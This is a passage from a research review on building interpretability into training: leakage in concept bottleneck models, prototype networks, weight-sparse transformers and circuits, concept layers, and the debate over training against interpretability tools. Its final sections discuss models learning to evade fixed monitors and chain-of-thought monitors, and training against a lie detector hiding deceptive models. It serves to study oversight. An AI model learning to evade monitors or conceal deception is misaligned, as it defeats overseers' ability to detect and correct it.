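| Goldfinch | 3.5 (97%) | 4 (98%) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| American crow | 4 (98%) | −4 (2%) | −40 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
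| Fish crow | 3 (95%) | −4 (2%) | −40 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The model identifies the goldfinch by its yellow belly, as intended. The two crows have the same concepts, so someone who knew only those would have to guess between them. But the model is 99.3% confident about each crow, because its "black wings" score is slightly higher for one species than for the other. A user sees that the bird has black wings, which is true but doesn't explain why the model chose one species over the other. The difference in scores might come from the sky behind the bird or a pattern too faint to see.

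Joint training encourages this. Lowering the fish crow's score from 4 to 3 raises the concept loss by 0.03. Koh and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for birds, so the total loss would rise by only 0.0003. Telling the crows apart lowers the label loss by about 0.69, more than 2,000 times as much.

Leakage can also make a model's answer worse after a correction. Suppose someone looks at the fish crow and confirms that it has black wings. For raw scores, Koh and colleagues replace the model's score with a high one from the training data, which might be 5 here. The American crow's total then rises to 7.5 and the fish crow's falls to −7.5, so confirming a true fact has changed a right answer to a wrong one. Correcting the concepts also made grades slightly worse in a joint X-ray model whose training gave the concepts little weight.

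*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount of leakage:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the uncertainty that remains. If half of the crow photographs show each species, the concepts leave one bit of uncertainty, equal to a coin toss. The scores remove it, so the leakage is one bit.

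Real models can leak a lot of extra information through their concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained X-ray models with a single concept each. For one of the ten concepts, predicting the grade from its true value gave a typical error of 0.80. The joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the joint model's 0.42 with all ten. The independent and sequential models had errors of 0.79 and 0.75, only slightly better than predicting from the true value.

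But training the steps separately does not always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) took a set of handwritten digits without any fours or fives and trained a network to score each one for "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the scores, told odd digits from even ones correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do this because the scores reflect how closely a digit resembles a 4 or a 5, which varies between digits.

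Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested a joint model on a task where the label depended on three concepts, but gave it only two of them. A classifier using just the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999.

### What a concept score responds to

Even a concept score that leaks nothing may not depend on the concept it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heat maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, while those for "leg color" missed the leg. Heat maps are weak evidence, but Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested the same thing in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* by changing the image. When they altered only parts irrelevant to a concept, its score still changed in many of the models.

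*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that models can predict the length of a bird's bill when the bill is not visible. The training labels probably encourage this. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote, so a network can do well by recognising the species and listing its usual features. Labelling each image separately may help. In a study of chest X-rays, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models trained with one set of concept labels per class used the same parts of the image for every concept. Models trained with labels for each image used different parts for different concepts, though some of these parts were outside the areas experts had marked.

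Anyone can check how a bottleneck model adds up its concept scores, but an ordinary neural network produces those scores, and it may detect "black wings" from any pattern that predicts them, whether or not people can understand it. If step 1 of the MIT group's argument is true of labels, it could also be true of concepts, because nothing in the design of a bottleneck prevents it.

### Attempts to stop the leak

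The easiest fix is to round each score to yes or no. In the crow example, both birds would then get "yes" for black wings, and the model would have to guess. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that rounding brought accuracy back down to about 50% on tasks where the concepts carried no information about the label. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about an image than expected, just as enough yes-or-no answers can identify an object even when the questions are odd.

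*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single bottleneck with a tree of smaller ones, each of which makes part of the decision. With one bottleneck, it is enough to have a number of random concepts proportional to the size of the network's internal description of an image to keep the classes apart. A tree with m decision points needs m times as many. The proof covers only random concepts, so we can conclude little from it about scores that joint training has shaped to carry extra information.

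Other researchers penalise leakage directly. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty lowered the leakage about the label from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the error in the concepts, from 0.220 to 0.107. About 70% of the measured leakage remained. The measures are still new. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores how much more the model's value for a concept reveals about the label and other concepts than the true value would. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether the model's scores for them predict the label better than their true values do.

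*Show and Tell* (2025) ties each concept to locations in the image. For each concept, 25 people saw the five test images with the highest scores and rated how well the name fitted. They rated the new model significantly better than an ordinary network. But this check would miss the leak in the crow example, because the five images with the highest scores for "black wings" would probably all show American crows, and the raters would agree that the birds had black wings.

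Recent papers also test whether correcting a model's concepts improves its answers. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), editing the concepts raised accuracy in classifying birds from 76.46% to 83.16%. The edits fixed 60.67% of the errors but made 9.92% of the correct answers wrong. The researchers also shuffled the concept labels and found that the benefit depended on matching each edit to the right concept.

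*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. However, the researchers gave the model a strong hint by choosing the concept that best indicated the correct class. A user who did not already know the species could not choose the concept this way.

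### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model with almost no leakage identified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A model that also had 500 unnamed internal values identified 73.31%.

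To keep such a model responsive to corrections, he adds a second label loss, which he calculates after setting every concept to its true value:

E[ L(f(g(x, with all concepts corrected)), y) ]

This trains the model to give the right answer after a correction, using the unnamed values for whatever the concepts leave out. The leaky model then benefited more from corrections than the other model did, and predicted the concepts about as well.

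Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's final step gave to a species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the leaky and non-leaky models, about as many as in two non-leaky models with different random starting points. He takes this as a strong sign that the leaky model uses the concepts in much the same way, and asks why people should call only the non-leaky model interpretable.

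The largest weights don't reliably show what decides the answer, though. In the cat classifier with 10,000 weak features, the ears had by far the largest weight but supplied only 27% of the score for a typical cat. Five hundred unnamed values could together outweigh the concepts in the same way. They evidently matter a lot, since accuracy is nearly 26 percentage points lower without them.

A model can also respond well to corrections without being readable. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same extra loss to an otherwise opaque network without training it to predict any concepts, and it too learned to respond to corrections.

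Espinosa Zarlenga's practical argument is stronger. When the list is incomplete, a model without leakage describes the bird just as incompletely and is wrong more often. A birdwatcher would reasonably choose the leaky model. A doctor might too, if its output also showed how much of the answer came from the unnamed part. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage could let a model use misleading shortcuts, but considers this a problem for neural networks in general.

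### Comparing an image with examples

Naming every useful concept is slow, and some visual details have no name. The prototype network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses examples instead. It learns a set of typical patches for each class, taken from the training photographs. It compares a new photograph with each patch and adds up the similarities to choose a label. A user might see that the network labelled a bird a cardinal because its head looks like the head in a particular training photograph.

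The network does not compare the patches as pictures. It compares its own internal descriptions of them, and if the squared distance between two descriptions is d², the similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a distance of 1 gives 0.7. Nothing in the formula requires two patches with similar descriptions to look alike to a person.

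Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that changes people barely notice could alter which image patches the network treated as similar. Some of these changes were deliberate attacks, but ordinary JPEG compression could have the same effect. Two copies of the same photograph of a bird, one saved at lower quality, could therefore come with different explanations.

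The final step is as easy to follow as in a concept bottleneck, and it has the same weakness. The explanation shows which patches matched but not why. When the network matches two birds' heads, a person assumes the match depends on the beak or the red feathers, but it may depend on marks left by image compression.

### Learning from human judgements

People can also guide a network by showing where they look or which things they find similar, without naming anything. Heo and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a model that answers questions about pictures to rank the regions of a picture in the same order people do.

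In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with records of which parts of photographs people find important. The more accurate networks tended to agree less with people. The researchers then added a loss term that pulls a network's gradient map towards the regions people find important. This improved both agreement and accuracy, so a network can become more accurate without agreeing less with people.

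Training a network to match a map of important regions has the same limit as marking irrelevant ones. If people look at a dog's face, the network can learn to be sensitive to the face and still use a texture there that nobody notices.

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used judgements of similarity instead. In a typical task of this kind, a person sees three pictures, perhaps a robin, an eagle and a truck, and picks the odd one out. If s is the similarity between two of the network's internal descriptions, the network's probability of picking the truck is

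exp(s_robin,eagle) / [exp(s_robin,eagle) + exp(s_robin,truck) + exp(s_eagle,truck)]

Training raises this probability when people pick the truck. Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained a teacher network to imitate human judgements, then used it to adjust other vision networks. The adjusted networks matched human judgements more closely, at fine and coarse levels of detail, and performed better on images unlike those in their training data.

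Training a network to match people's similarity judgments makes its mistakes easier to understand, since it is more likely to confuse a robin with another bird than with a truck. But the loss depends only on the similarities, and many different features can produce the same similarities. A network could place robins near eagles because both have wings, or because photographs of both contain the same faint pattern. If the wings and the pattern always appear together, asking people more questions about ordinary photographs would not show which one the network uses. Researchers would need images that contain one without the other, such as the metamers that Feather and colleagues made to test which differences a network ignores.

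## Can language models be trained to be readable inside?

An image classifier can rely on patterns that people cannot see, but a language model's input is text that people can read. The computation between input and output is harder to understand. The model turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it predicts the next word, and few of those numbers stand for anything a person could name. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. For language models, building interpretability into training therefore mostly means making the internal computation simpler, without limiting which parts of the input the model may use.

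An early attempt focused on neurons, each of which may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition. In 2022, researchers introduced the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that only a few are strongly active at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that this increased the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But a neuron with a clear meaning can still connect to thousands of others, too many for anyone to follow.

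### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the connections in small models that they trained on Python code.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each position in the list is a channel. Neurons read from and write to these channels, one token at a time. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. Each weight is the strength of one connection, such as from a channel to a neuron. In an ordinary "dense" model with 2,048 channels, each neuron reads from all of them.

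Gao and colleagues trained their models in a repeating cycle.

1. They adjusted all the weights to make the model's predictions better, as in standard training.
2. In each weight matrix, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero.
3. They went back to step 1, keeping fewer weights each time during the first half of training, until they reached the target number.

A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if the next adjustment makes it large enough to keep. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron reads from a handful of channels. Such a neuron could not add up the 10,000 faint clues in the earlier cat classifier example, because it would need a nonzero weight for each clue.

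### Isolating a circuit

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one, it must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activity over the training data, so it no longer carries information about the current input. An optimisation procedure then sets the switches to minimise

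task loss + c · (number of nodes left on)

where c controls how much weight the procedure gives to a small circuit. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The measure of interpretability is the average number of edges in a circuit across the tasks. Edges are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, and a circuit with fewer of them gives a person less to understand. The circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code about equally well.

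Part of that difference comes from how edges are counted. The procedure removes only nodes, so a dense circuit keeps every connection between the remaining nodes. In a dense model, ten neurons that each read from the same ten channels have 100 edges, even if most of them hardly matter. Gao and colleagues agree that removing edges directly would be better.

Each circuit passed two tests. It was sufficient, meaning the model could still do the task with everything else switched off. It was also necessary, meaning the model did badly when only the circuit was switched off.

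### How one model closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps.

First, two neurons near the input process each token. One activates on any opening quotation mark, so it detects where the string began. The other is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type.

Then an attention head carries the type to the end of the string. An attention head decides how much to take from each earlier token by comparing a number from the current token, the query, with a number from the earlier one, the key:

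share taken from token i = exp(query · key_i) / Σ_j exp(query · key_j)

Here the first neuron supplies the key. Suppose the query is 10, and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at the 19 other tokens. The opening mark then gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 19), or 99.9%, of the head's attention, and the head copies the second neuron's value from there. The model predicts a double quotation mark if that value is positive and a single one if it is negative.

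This explanation describes a whole computation, whereas a heat map could only have shown that the opening mark mattered. The circuit's main components are also fairly isolated, with 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses. Some but not all of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, including in code unrelated to the task.

A second circuit allowed a stronger test because it predicted mistakes that nobody had looked for. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A high average means a nested list.

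Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, two brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, and one averages 0.05. Two brackets among 40 tokens also average 0.05, so a long nested list can have the same average as a short flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did fail on long nested lists, and that dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. They could also make the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it.

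The researchers worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. These are the best cases, because they chose circuits that looked simple. They could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. In the harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

### Can a small circuit be misleading?

Switching off most of a network can change how the rest of it behaves. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. It measured circuits by number of nodes, which avoids the problem with counting edges. In two of the three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. In the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

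He then asked whether the circuits showed what the models really did. One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In all the sentences used to find the circuit, the two people were of opposite sexes, so two rules give the right answer:

- use the pronoun that fits the first name
- use the pronoun that does not fit the second name.

The full model was right 81% of the time when both names were of the same sex, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well. Many of those circuits followed the second rule, so someone who read one of them would get a clear and simple but false account of the model.

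The search could also find a circuit for a task that makes no sense. Drori had it look for a circuit that predicts "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". In other circuits, nodes had a different meaning than in the complete model.

A reader's comment on the post suggests how this can happen. Many nodes in a large network have effects that cancel out, so the search can produce almost any result by choosing which of them to switch off. The reader proposes letting an adversary choose which supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works whatever the adversary chooses.

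Drori's circuits may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, because he set the unused nodes to zero rather than to their average. He thinks averages might have been better, but a circuit for matching a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail the strictest test, which requires that replacing an irrelevant node's activity with any value it takes on other text makes no difference. Drori says his criticism of the search for circuits has little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The failures on long lists are useful evidence because they occurred in complete models, with nothing switched off.

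### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search. In July 2026 they reported testing whether single weights have a meaning across all of a model's training text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write short rules describing those places.

A good rule should say when the weight matters and when it does not. To check this, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

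recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Recovery is 100% if the weight is needed only where the rule applies. They also calculated recovery for the opposite rule, where it should be near 0%. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the rule was "the token is 'import' or 'from'", two words that Python programs use to load other code. Recovery was 100% for this rule and 0% for its opposite.

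A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule had a recovery of at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text, and the opposite rule had a recovery of at most 0.25. The strict test also required the best rule to hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
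| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, where the sparse model had about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. The paper's abstract gives a more generous range for interpretable weights, 12 to 31%. The percentages varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Some weights may have failed only because the rules could not express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

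A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it does. Still, single weights can reveal structure that isn't visible from the neuron's activity alone. One neuron in the Python model was active for numbers, and its input weights responded separately to numbers with one, two or three digits.

Drori reports training each sparse model alongside a separate dense one, with connections between them that he did not use in his results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead describe his sparse model as a hybrid with a sparse core and a dense output stage, and they credit this design with a better balance between sparsity and performance. Drori mentions no dense output stage, so the hybrid's advantage still needs evidence. The models from Gao and colleagues do contain one dense part, a table that adjusts the prediction according to the last token alone. The table improves predictions and is easy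 to understand because it only records which tokens tend to follow which.

### The price of sparse weights

For a model of a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since training has more places to put the connections. But training on more text improved predictions and generally made the circuits larger.

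Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Computer chips are a large part of the reason. The fastest circuits on an Nvidia H100 multiply solid blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second. Scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks, so they have to use the rest of the chip, which performs only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help but think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

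They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, 3,500 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million. The comparison is rough, because the positions of the zeros also store information, but the gap is still very large, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-3. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look in them for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. They concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

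### Making an existing model easier to read

The researchers working on sparse weights train interpretable models from scratch, though this was never their main goal. In a short post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls training from scratch "a downside of our approach", which they accept because it produces such clean circuits.

Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one next to it. They added "bridges" that translate activity between the two models at every layer. They changed the channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect, and the researchers call both preliminary.

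Other methods leave out the sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W in a finished model with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A · B

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, much like a neuron in a sparse model. When the replacements were equally accurate, circuits built from these units needed fewer edges than those from methods that train a substitute network, and the method used less than 1% as much data. In Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, it replaced only one matrix at a time. In GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, it replaced all 48 main matrices at once, after some further training of the new weights.

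If this works for whole large models, it would weaken the case for changing how models are trained. But Yan and colleagues also find circuits by freezing the unused units at their average values, so Drori's objection may apply to their circuits too. A circuit with few edges may also still contain units whose meaning a person cannot explain.

Removing weights from a finished model is less promising. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that this did not simplify the computation in a vision transformer. In one model, the circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights than before, but they made up a slightly larger share of the remaining weights and involved more nodes on average. A circuit can therefore have fewer weights just because the whole network does.

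Further training can also replace the computation that someone wanted to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training a finished model until its attention heads take information from only a few tokens. In GPT-2, only about 40 to 50% of the most important heads for two tasks were the same before and after this training. The paper presents this change as intended, since the aim is a simpler model, but an explanation of the new model would be an unreliable guide to the old one.

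Ordinary models may also be more readable than researchers assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a normally trained language model's computation can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. Individual neurons can still be hard to name, but the result suggests that standard training leaves more usable structure than the argument about superposition implies.

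### Language models with built-in concepts

Another approach gives the model a list of named concepts to use, as concept bottlenecks do for images. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a layer that can be inserted into an existing language model. The layer expresses the model's internal activity in terms of concepts that a person can inspect and change, and it needs no examples labelled with concepts. The paper reports that the altered models performed about as well as the originals and mostly gave the same answers.

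Guide Labs built concepts into its language model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights, from the start. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the company extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with these concepts.

The concept layer sits just before the last step, where the model gives each possible next word a score. The score is an exact sum:

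score = contributions of named concepts + contribution of everything else

For example, the word "Paris" might get 5 points from a concept for France, 2 from one for capital cities and 1 from the unnamed part. A user who wanted the model to stop talking about France could turn that concept down without retraining.

The concept layer seems to hurt performance less than sparse weights do. Guide Labs trained models with and without the layer, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computation. The layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and the concepts contributed a larger share of each score. On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

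The company that makes the model produced all of these results and designed the measures of interpretability. The comparison with other open models is hard to interpret because they differ in training data and design as well as in the concept layer. Comparing models with and without the layer gives better evidence of its drawbacks.

One reason the model loses so little performance is that the constraint is much weaker. The concept layer holds 4% of the model's weights. Most of the rest are in the transformer that computes how strongly each concept applies, and the sum does not show how it computes this. The concept for France could respond to something other than France or carry hidden information about the next word, as the concept scores of image classifiers sometimes do. The circuit for closing strings, by contrast, covers every step from the input to the answer, but only for a single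 simple task.

| Model | Nonzero weights | What people can read |
|---|---|---|
| Drori's sparse models | 0.5 to 1.3 million | Circuits for three language tasks, some of them misleading |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse models | Up to tens of millions | Circuits for simple Python tasks |
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion | Named concepts just before the output |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 27 billion | Small circuits through one matrix |

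Steerling-8B is large enough for practical use. The models whose computation people can follow from beginning to end, at least for simple tasks, have hundreds or thousands of times fewer nonzero weights than Steerling-8B.

### Training choices that affect readability by accident

Developers also affect how readable a model is without trying to. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian dishes whenever someone mentions food. They used seven training methods, each adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. They then tested whether four tools could find the quirk from a model's internal activity while the model processed text unrelated to the quirk.

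One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in distilled models, or students, which learned the quirk from the answers of a model that already had it. Some differences were larger. When the first model had learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, the oracle identified the quirk in its students only 5.6% of the time.

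The order of the training data made little difference, at least for the one quirk tested. The base model and the source of the data mattered more. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, although earlier research found that it made quirks harder to detect.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest a reason for the effect of distillation. Data written to teach a quirk has an unnatural style, which may leave a trace that the tools detect. A student model learns the quirk only from ordinary answers, so it may not acquire the trace. If so, tools that work well on specially trained test models could do much worse on a model that learned a bad habit during normal training. In all three sets of models, the versions that learned the quirk as part of a realistic training process were also among the hardest for the oracle to read.

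The models had only about a billion weights, and the quirks were much simpler than a habit such as deception. In the main tests, the tools could also compare each model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk, which may not be possible in practice. The experiment still supports one part of the MIT group's argument, that training affects how well people can explain a model. Two models can behave almost identically even if one is much harder to read, so a developer who tests only behaviour would not notice that a change in training had made the model less readable.

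## Does training on an explanation spoil the explanation?

Developers can make a model easier to interpret by constraining its structure during training, for instance by holding most of its weights at zero or by passing every answer through a layer of named concepts. They can also run an interpretability tool during training and reward the model based on the tool's output. For example, a developer could train a probe to detect dishonesty, then train the model until the probe no longer detects any.

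A weight fixed at zero stays at zero during training, but a probe's output depends on the model's internal activity, which training changes. Models can learn to avoid detection by a fixed monitor without changing the behaviour that the monitor is meant to detect.

Image classifiers also carry this risk. A network could in principle match a target gradient map by adding the same function to every logit, which would change none of its answers. Concept bottlenecks combine the two approaches. Their predictions are computed from concept scores, as the structure requires, but the scores are themselves trained and can still leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

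### The case against

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the objection its best-known name in 2025, when he called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule, quoted in Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is that a developer may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what a tool reveals about that method. People use these tools to find out when a model is misbehaving, and Mowshowitz expects training on them to destroy that ability. Byrnes also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

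The objection can hold even if the training improves the models. Suppose a company has 100 models, 20 of which lie, and a detector that flags 18 of the liars and 4 of the honest models. If the company uses only the 78 models that pass, 2 of them lie, or 2.6%. Now suppose it trains all 100 until they pass, and this makes 10 of the liars honest. Only 10 liars remain, but they make up 10% of the models that pass, and the detector can no longer help find them.

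Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that internal activity deserves special protection. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for what people want. A reader replied that after training on a model's answers, a company can still check the model's written reasoning, and then the internal activity behind it. But if the company trains on the internal activity and the warning signs disappear, the reader argued, it has nothing deeper left to check.

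Nanda answered that there are several ways to check a model's internal activity, so more complex probes or other tools may still work even if simple probes stop working. That is possible, but the company would need evidence that the remaining tools were unaffected.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. According to Nanda, the current convention is that developers may train on a model's behaviour but should not train on its chain of thought. OpenAI's stated practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, the programs that score a model's work during training.

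Under this convention, the company protects the legibility of the chain of thought by not training on it. The company gives up a signal that might improve the model so that people can keep using the chain of thought as evidence. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) cites earlier research in which models trained against chain-of-thought monitors learned to evade them. The reader who answered Nanda claims that both Anthropic and OpenAI have at times departed from the convention.

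Keeping graders away from the chain of thought doesn't make it faithful. It only removes one reason for it to become less so.

### Arguments for trying it

Nanda supports the research but has not decided whether anyone should use the results to train the most advanced models. He mainly argues that some goals are easier to specify through a model's internal activity than through its answers. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model was honest for the right reasons or only because it detected that someone was watching, and its answers could be the same in both cases.

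He also questions whether there is a reliable test to spoil, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts. This weakens the objection for today's tools. But training on today's tools might also make better future tools less useful, and a company might want to protect those.

Nanda thinks companies are unlikely to adopt the method soon because it would complicate their carefully optimised training systems. A commenter estimates that the changes would take a few days at most. Another worries that if a technique appears to stop a model from cheating, companies may use it until someone shows that it hides the cheating. This commenter thinks companies should first have to show that it doesn't.

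Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a broader programme, which the company calls intentional design. The aim is to see what each training example would teach a model, then choose which of those lessons it learns. For example, ordinary training on a maths solution written in pirate language makes the model better at maths and more likely to talk like a pirate.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder. For each feature that the autoencoder finds, the company calculates

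score = average over tokens of [feature's activity · (feature's direction · gradient)]

The gradient here measures how the training loss changes with the model's internal activity. A score far from zero for a feature labelled "pirate speech" means training on the example would noticeably change how the model uses that feature. Goodfire reports that deleting this part of the update doesn't work for long, because pirate speech still lowers the loss and the model learns it another way. The company therefore looks for methods that don't work against the training data, a principle it calls "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that computes the updates.

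Its main example is *Features as Rewards*, a study of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) that Goodfire published in February 2026. The method uses a probe to reward the model for avoiding hallucinations, but the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire says the method worked over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

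The frozen copy makes this a milder case than the one Mowshowitz describes. The copy processes the text the model wrote, and the probe and the copy together in effect grade that text, so the model can change its reward only by writing something different.

To keep an independent check, Goodfire proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, but a company can use slower, more thorough ones for a single test before release. Goodfire suggests activation oracles for testing, but concedes that tools based on the same assumptions may fail together. Szablewski and colleagues also found that the oracles' success depends heavily on how a model acquired the habit they are meant to detect.

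*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* criticises the programme as another case of the forbidden technique, but leaves open whether choosing among parts of an update makes a real difference. A commenter on Nanda's post objects to the business model and suspects Goodfire will sell such methods to the leading AI companies. Nanda doubts this, partly because there are only about five possible customers and they could redo the work themselves.

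### Conditions under which it might be safe

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky about language models, but defends a different design based on his account of the human brain. People feel compassion when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. Byrnes argues that this reward changes what people want, while wrong predictions separately change what they believe, so the reward doesn't directly train the beliefs it responds to. He later added that the reward could still reinforce deception that happened to go undetected. Current language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way, so his argument doesn't support training them on interpretability tools.

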